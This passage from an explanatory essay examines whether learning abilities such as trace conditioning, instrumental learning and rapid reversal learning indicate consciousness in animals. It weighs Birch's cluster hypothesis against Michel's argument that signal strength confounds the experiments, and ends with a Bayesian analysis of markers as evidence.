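If a weak signal caused the failure in step 1, step 2 does not follow, and the conclusion about the animal loses its support.

Michel calls the functions that researchers use in this way "The List". According to *Consciousness doesn't do that*, it includes:

- Trace conditioning, or learning that one event predicts another after a gap in time
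- Instrumental learning, or learning which actions bring rewards or avoid harm
- Rapid reversal learning, or adjusting quickly when a learned rule switches to its opposite
- Cross-modal integration, or combining information from different senses
- Motivational trade-offs, such as putting up with something unpleasant for a large enough reward
- Responding to painkillers
- Metacognition, or monitoring one's own mental processes
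- Episodic memory, or remembering particular past events
- Planning
- Recognising oneself in a mirror
- Play

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compiled a longer list of 53 features that might indicate a capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience and looked for them in 12 groups of animals. It also asked which features can occur unconsciously in people. Simple forms of learning and reactions to harmful stimuli were the most likely to do so. Comatose patients may pull a leg away when someone pinches it, for example, so withdrawing a limb is poor evidence of conscious pain.

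### Abilities that come and go together

*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) avoids claiming that any of these functions requires consciousness. Its facilitation hypothesis is that, all else being equal, conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier to use on that stimulus than unconscious perception does. Abilities form a cluster if they appear and disappear together. Birch thinks a single ability will not convince critics, who can say that the animal does unconsciously what people happen to do consciously.

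Birch's three examples are trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning. The evidence on cross-modal learning is mixed. Watching someone's lips can change which speech sound people hear. Palmer and Ramsey reported in 2012 that this effect vanished when flash suppression hid the lips, but the suppression may have left too weak a visual signal to produce it. In 2018 Scott and colleagues reported that people could learn to associate a sound with an image when they perceived both unconsciously. Birch suspects that some of those people consciously heard the sound, a spoken name, without recognising it as a name.

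To test whether bees are conscious, Birch proposes first checking that they have the abilities in the cluster. Researchers would then try to make the bees' perception unconscious, for example by masking or distraction, and see whether the whole cluster disappeared while less demanding abilities survived. Birch argues that this pattern would be evidence both that the abilities involve consciousness and that the procedure had removed it.

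But a weaker signal would produce the same pattern if the abilities in the cluster all need a strong signal, because they would fail together while easier abilities remained. Birch's hypothesis is about the difference between conscious and unconscious perception with all else fixed, which ought to include signal strength. A fair test would therefore also need an unmasked stimulus that the bees discriminated no better than the masked one.

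Crump, a contributor to Birch and colleagues, suggests using visual illusions as markers. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks larger when small circles surround it closely. In the Ponzo illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer because of where it lies between converging lines. In people, hidden stimuli produce the Ebbinghaus illusion but not the Ponzo illusion, so Crump takes seeing the Ponzo illusion as a sign of consciousness. But the Ponzo illusion may just need a stronger signal. In the same collection, Halina, Harrison and Klein warn that a supposed cluster may be a "clutter" of abilities that happen to occur together. They think researchers need to know something about the underlying mechanisms to tell the difference. Even a real cluster would be little help if its abilities occurred together because they all needed strong signals.

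### A tone, a gap and a puff of air

The best-known experimental evidence for any of these markers comes from eyeblink conditioning. In delay conditioning, a tone begins just before a puff of air to the eye, and the two end together. After enough repetitions, people blink when they hear the tone. In trace conditioning, the tone ends 500 to 1,000 milliseconds before the puff begins.

Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, tested healthy volunteers and amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampal formation, a part of the brain involved in memory. Afterwards they assessed whether people had noticed when the air puff came relative to the tone. The patients learned delay conditioning at a normal rate but failed to learn trace conditioning. Healthy volunteers learned delay conditioning whether or not they had noticed the timing, but only those who had noticed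 it learned trace conditioning. Clark and Squire therefore suggested that trace conditioning could be used to study awareness in animals.

The volunteers who failed were unaware of the rule, but they could presumably hear the tone, which was not hidden, and feel the puff. At most, the experiment shows that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge of how two events are related. It does not compare conscious with unconscious perception of the events, which is what Birch's hypothesis is about. The amnesic patients also failed, though they too presumably heard the tone and felt the puff. An animal with rich experience could likewise fail because it has a poor memory.

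The groups were also small. Clark's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* reports that the main comparison for trace conditioning was between seven aware people and seven unaware people. In a later experiment with a single tone and 20 people in each group, awareness correlated with conditioned blinking at 0.49 in trace conditioning and −0.13 in delay conditioning. The difference between those correlations just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

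An experiment that Clark, Manns and Squire published in 2001 gives better evidence that the two kinds of conditioning differ. Puffs followed about half of the tones, in an irregular order. People in this situation commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a puff more after several tones without one and less after several puffs. In trace conditioning, people blinked more when they expected a puff, but in delay conditioning they blinked more after a run of puffs, when they expected one least. It is hard to see how differences in the strength of the tone's signal could produce these opposite patterns. Expectation seems to matter for trace conditioning in a way that it does not for delay conditioning, at least in people.

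### Who learns without noticing the rule

Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing Clark and Squire's finding that people can learn delay conditioning without noticing the rule. Birch reports that two later studies, one of them by Knuttinen and colleagues (2001), confirmed that people unaware of the rule do not fully learn trace conditioning. But Knuttinen and colleagues found that awareness helped with delay conditioning too. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments using Clark and Squire's procedure, in which only people who had noticed the rule learned either task. Lovibond, in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, disguised the rule in a delay experiment with 166 people and found that noticing it was strongly related to learning to blink.

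Birch replies that trace conditioning could depend on consciousness even if delay conditioning does too. That is true, but the proposed test on bees uses delay conditioning as an example of an ability that should survive without consciousness. If delay conditioning also depends on consciousness, researchers need a different comparison.

In Clark and Squire's follow-up, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), explaining the rule to people in advance helped them learn trace conditioning. But when the researchers explained the rule and then gave people a distracting task, trace conditioning suffered. Conscious knowledge of the rule is therefore not enough for trace conditioning, though it might still be necessary. Refuting that would require showing that someone can learn trace conditioning without this knowledge.

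People may be able to learn associations unconsciously while asleep. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, cites a 2012 experiment in which Arzi and colleagues paired tones with pleasant and unpleasant smells while people slept. People sniff more deeply at pleasant smells, and the sleepers began to sniff more deeply at the tones paired with those smells. They still did so after waking, with no awareness of having learned anything. *Neural Dynamics of Associative Learning during Human Sleep* reports brain recordings from this kind of conditioning during non-REM sleep. Michel adds that trace conditioning can occur under anaesthesia.

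These results are the most direct counterexamples to the claim that trace conditioning requires consciousness. The evidence from sleep is not conclusive, because people sometimes dream in non-REM sleep and may forget what they experienced, and because sniffing may be easier to condition than blinking. Still, a sleeper who briefly experienced a tone would probably not have worked out what the tone predicted, so the sleep experiment counts strongly against Clark and Squire's claim that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge.

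### Attention and the strength of the tone

Michel explains the effect of distraction without appealing to consciousness. Attention suppresses the signals that people are ignoring, so a distracting task weakens the signal from the tone. Trace conditioning is harder than delay conditioning and needs a stronger signal, so distraction impairs it more.

Independent evidence suggests that trace conditioning is harder. *Human Fear Conditioning and Extinction in Neuroimaging* reports that people need more trials to learn it. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* compared bees trained with a 4.5-second gap between stimuli to bees trained with overlapping stimuli. With the gap, fewer bees learned to respond, and those that did responded less consistently.

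To see how the explanation could work, suppose an attended tone produces a signal of 3 units that halves every 500 milliseconds after the tone ends, and learning requires a signal of at least 0.5 units when the puff arrives.

| Condition | Signal when tone and puff overlap | Signal after a one-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to the tone | 3 | 0.75 |
| Distracted, with the signal halved | 1.5 | 0.375 |

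In the model, distraction prevents only trace conditioning, because the signal falls below 0.5 only in that case. The model also predicts that a louder tone would restore trace conditioning in distracted people, even if they never notice the rule. On Clark and Squire's account, the louder tone should help only if it makes people notice the rule.

Experiments on animals give Michel's explanation mixed support. In mice, distracting stimuli during the gap reduced trace conditioning. *Potentiation rather than distraction in a trace fear conditioning procedure* found no such effect in rats. A ten-second gap weakened their learning, but adding a flashing light or an intermittent noise did not weaken it further, and in one experiment the light strengthened learning about the main stimulus. Perhaps the light and noise did not distract the rats much. Michel's explanation depends most on how much a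 distracting task weakens the tone's signal in people, which nobody seems to have measured.

The explanation also does not cover all of the human evidence. A weaker signal from the tone may explain why distracted people fail, but it does not account for the gambler's fallacy results, and there is no reason to think that amnesic patients received a weaker signal. The patients probably fail because of memory, since their difficulty seems to be with bridging the gap. Knuttinen and colleagues note that trace conditioning of the eyeblink depends on the hippocampus in rabbits when the gap is 500 milliseconds and in rats when it is 250.

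Michel adds that it would be odd for something as simple as trace conditioning to need consciousness when delay conditioning does not. According to *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, trace conditioning might need it because the brain cannot have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events at every possible interval, so the learner has to keep the first event in mind and form a hypothesis about what it predicts. But *Trace conditioning in insects* describes a less demanding way to bridge the gap, in which activity in a network of neurons outlasts the stimulus. Gottlieb cites a 2022 experiment by Grover and colleagues in which fruit flies bridged gaps of up to 20 seconds, so if bridging a gap requires conscious thought, fruit flies must be capable of it.

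### Learning from rewards

The results of experiments on instrumental conditioning conflict more directly. In 2008 Pessiglione and colleagues showed people masked symbols. Pressing a button after one symbol brought a reward, and pressing it after another brought a punishment. People learned to press more often after the rewarded symbol, although the mask kept them from seeing it. Skora and colleagues later found that instrumental learning failed with masked and suppressed stimuli, and concluded that it requires consciousness.

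Michel attributes the failures to weak signals, and a weak signal does severely handicap learning. Suppose pressing the button always wins after symbol A and always loses after symbol B. Someone with a d′ of 2 recognises the symbol 84% of the time, so pressing wins 84% of the time when they think they see A and 16% of the time when they think they see B. They could notice this difference within a few trials.

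With a d′ of 0.2, they recognise the symbol only 54% of the time, so the winning rates are 54% and 46%. They would need about 600 presses of each kind to detect that difference reliably. Even after learning the rule perfectly, they would choose correctly only 54% of the time. An experiment with a few hundred trials could easily find no learning, whether or not consciousness plays any part in learning.

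Michel cites three other cases as evidence that instrumental learning can happen without consciousness: rats with spinal cords disconnected from the brain, headless cockroaches, and monkeys with blindsight. Kato and colleagues trained the monkeys to find a hidden area by moving their eyes. When the monkeys found it, a cue appeared in the blind part of their visual field. They learned where the area was, yet kept searching after finding it, as if they did not know the cue had appeared.

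If blindsight leaves a stronger signal than masking does, that could explain why the monkeys learned and Skora and colleagues' participants did not. But the tasks also differ. In Pessiglione and colleagues' task, people had to tell two symbols apart before they acted. Kato and colleagues' monkeys only had to register a cue that appeared after they acted, so the cue worked more like a reward than an instruction. The monkeys' continued searching is also weak evidence that they were unaware of the cue, since a monkey might have seen it faintly and not trusted it.

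Learning in the spinal cord resembles the human task even less, because the cord learns to avoid a harmful stimulus that reaches it directly and doesn't have to tell pictures apart. If an isolated spinal cord is not conscious, and Birch does not entirely rule out that it is, this refutes the claim that all instrumental learning requires consciousness. It leaves open whether people need to be conscious of a symbol to learn how to respond to it. Pessiglione and colleagues' result is a much closer comparison, and the best way to resolve its conflict with Skora and colleagues' result is to repeat the task with masks that leave different amounts of signal.

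### Learning how far to trust an arrow

For rapid reversal learning, Birch relies on *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness* (Travers, Frith and Shea, 2017). People responded to a target on the left or right of a screen after an arrow had pointed to one side. In the first experiment, they pressed a button, and the arrow pointed towards the target on 75% of trials in one block of 100 and on 25% in another. In the second, they moved their eyes to the target, and the arrow pointed towards it on 50%, 69% or 88% of trials in blocks of 33 to 38. Nobody told them when the arrow's reliability changed.

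Arrows that pointed the right way made people faster, whether the arrows were visible or hidden. The size of this effect changed with the arrows' reliability when they were visible, but not when they were hidden. The Bayes factors in the table compare the hypothesis that people adjusted to the arrows' reliability with the hypothesis that they did not.

| | Button presses | Eye movements |
|---|---|---|
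| People analysed | 26 | 28 |
| Duration of hidden and visible arrows | 33 and 400 ms | 49 and 400 ms |
| d′ for hidden and visible arrows | −0.01 and 4.38 | 0.9 and 4.0 |
| Visible arrows: evidence for adjusting | 52.4 | 8.9 |
| Hidden arrows: evidence against adjusting | 3.3 | 21.6 |

In the second experiment, seven of the 14 people shown hidden arrows could tell their direction better than chance. Travers and colleagues argue that this makes their test conservative, since any awareness of the arrows should have made learning more likely. Their argument addresses the worry that people were partly aware, but not the difference in signal strength, which was very large in both experiments.

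A short calculation suggests that the difference could explain the result. People identified the direction of the hidden arrows 65% of the time in the second experiment. If the arrow was right on 88% of trials, its apparent direction would have matched the target on only 61%:

0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.12 = 0.61

In a block of about 35 trials, chance moves the percentage of arrows that seem right by around 8 points, so people could hardly have distinguished a block in which hidden arrows were right 88% of the time from one in which they were right 50% of the time. People identified visible arrows 96% of the time, so a visible arrow that was right on 88% of trials would have seemed right on 85%, which is easy to tell from 50%. The calculation assumes that the visibility test measured all the signal available for learning. It may not have, because hidden arrows sped up responses in the first experiment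 even though people were guessing their direction.

The experiment is therefore open to the objection Michel raised against Ben-Haim and colleagues' comparison of long and short cues. A better comparison would use visible arrows so faint or noisy that people identify them only 65% of the time.

Birch's description of the task as reversal learning also needs some qualification. When visible arrows mostly pointed the wrong way, people stopped being faster on the side the arrow pointed to, but did not become significantly faster on the other side. They may have learned to ignore the arrows, or learned the opposite rule while an automatic pull towards the side the arrow pointed to cancelled out its effect.

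Travers and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion than their title suggests. They say that consciousness may not be strictly necessary for any task, and that people might learn from hidden arrows given more than 100 trials. There is some evidence from animals that slow reversal learning can happen without consciousness. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022) describes cats lacking a midbrain and forebrain that learned which of two tones predicted a shock, then learned the reverse when researchers switched the tones. If reversal learning is a marker of consciousness at all, its speed must matter, but a stronger signal also makes learning faster.

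### Whether a marker can be evidence without being proof

Michel concludes that, for now, finding most of the listed functions in an animal should not make a sceptic any more confident that the animal is conscious. The exceptions are metacognition and overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule, for which Michel thinks better-designed experiments provide some preliminary evidence.

Two informal responses from 2026 resist this conclusion. In the comments on *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel is drawn to treating the list as "suggestive indicators" that make consciousness in an animal more plausible. In an online comment on a summary of Michel's paper, written with the help of AI, Simkin argues that a marker that sometimes occurs unconsciously can still be evidence, as long as it is more likely in conscious animals than in unconscious ones after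 accounting for signal strength. On this view, Michel has refuted claims that a function requires consciousness more decisively than claims that it is weak evidence of consciousness.

Bayes's rule makes the disagreement precise:

odds after finding the marker = odds before × P(marker if conscious) / P(marker if not conscious)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that crabs are conscious, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a marker has a ratio of 1.5, finding it in crabs raises the chance to 27%. If the ratio is 1, the chance stays at 20%, no matter how impressive the behaviour is.

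Simkin is therefore right that a marker can be evidence of consciousness without requiring it. But the ratio can't be large if unconscious systems often have the marker too. If 80% of unconscious animals would show it, the ratio is at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. The isolated spinal cords and headless cockroaches suggest that simple instrumental learning is a marker that unconscious systems often have.

Long lists also make it easy to count the same evidence repeatedly. If all eleven markers listed earlier had a ratio of 1.5 and were independent, finding them all would raise the chance from 20% to 96%. But if they all just reflected strong signals and a good memory, finding the others would add little after the first. Birch wants abilities that occur together because a cluster is harder to explain away, but each ability adds less evidence the more closely it is tied to the others.

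Birch uses an analogy with medicine. Doctors know how much a symptom raises the chance of a disease because they can often confirm the diagnosis by other means and count how many patients had the symptom. But nobody can independently confirm which animals are conscious, so the ratios have to come from experiments on people or from theories. Browning, another contributor to Birch and colleagues, questions the assumption that consciousness does the same things in other animals as in people.

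Theories of consciousness also disagree about what trace conditioning shows, and Gottlieb argues that it is clearly evidence of consciousness on only a few of them. On global workspace theory, an animal that learns across the gap probably holds the first stimulus in a workspace, which would make the animal conscious. On many higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the animal represents itself as being in that state. Fruit flies almost certainly can't do this, so on those theories their success with 20-second gaps is no reason to think they are conscious.

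Gottlieb also thinks that evidence has to do more than raise a hypothesis's probability. It should make the hypothesis more likely than not, and there should probably be an explanatory connection between the evidence and the hypothesis. A man who takes birth control pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills are not evidence that he won't. This example doesn't count against Simkin's proposal, because the pills don't change the man's chance of pregnancy and so have a likelihood ratio of 1. A marker that raises the chance that crabs are conscious from 20% to 27% could matter to someone deciding how cautiously to treat them, even though it leaves consciousness unlikely.

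Defenders of the list need a reason to think that the ratio is above 1, and experiments that compare strong conscious signals with weak unconscious ones do not provide one. To show that the ratio is exactly 1, Michel would have to show that unconscious systems perform the function about as readily as conscious ones, and flaws in those experiments are not enough to show this. The evidence for it is fairly good for simple instrumental learning, suggestive for trace conditioning, and thin for rapid reversal learning. For functions like the last two, a sceptic can reasonably decline to change their estimate much, but it is also hard to rule out that a small change is justified.
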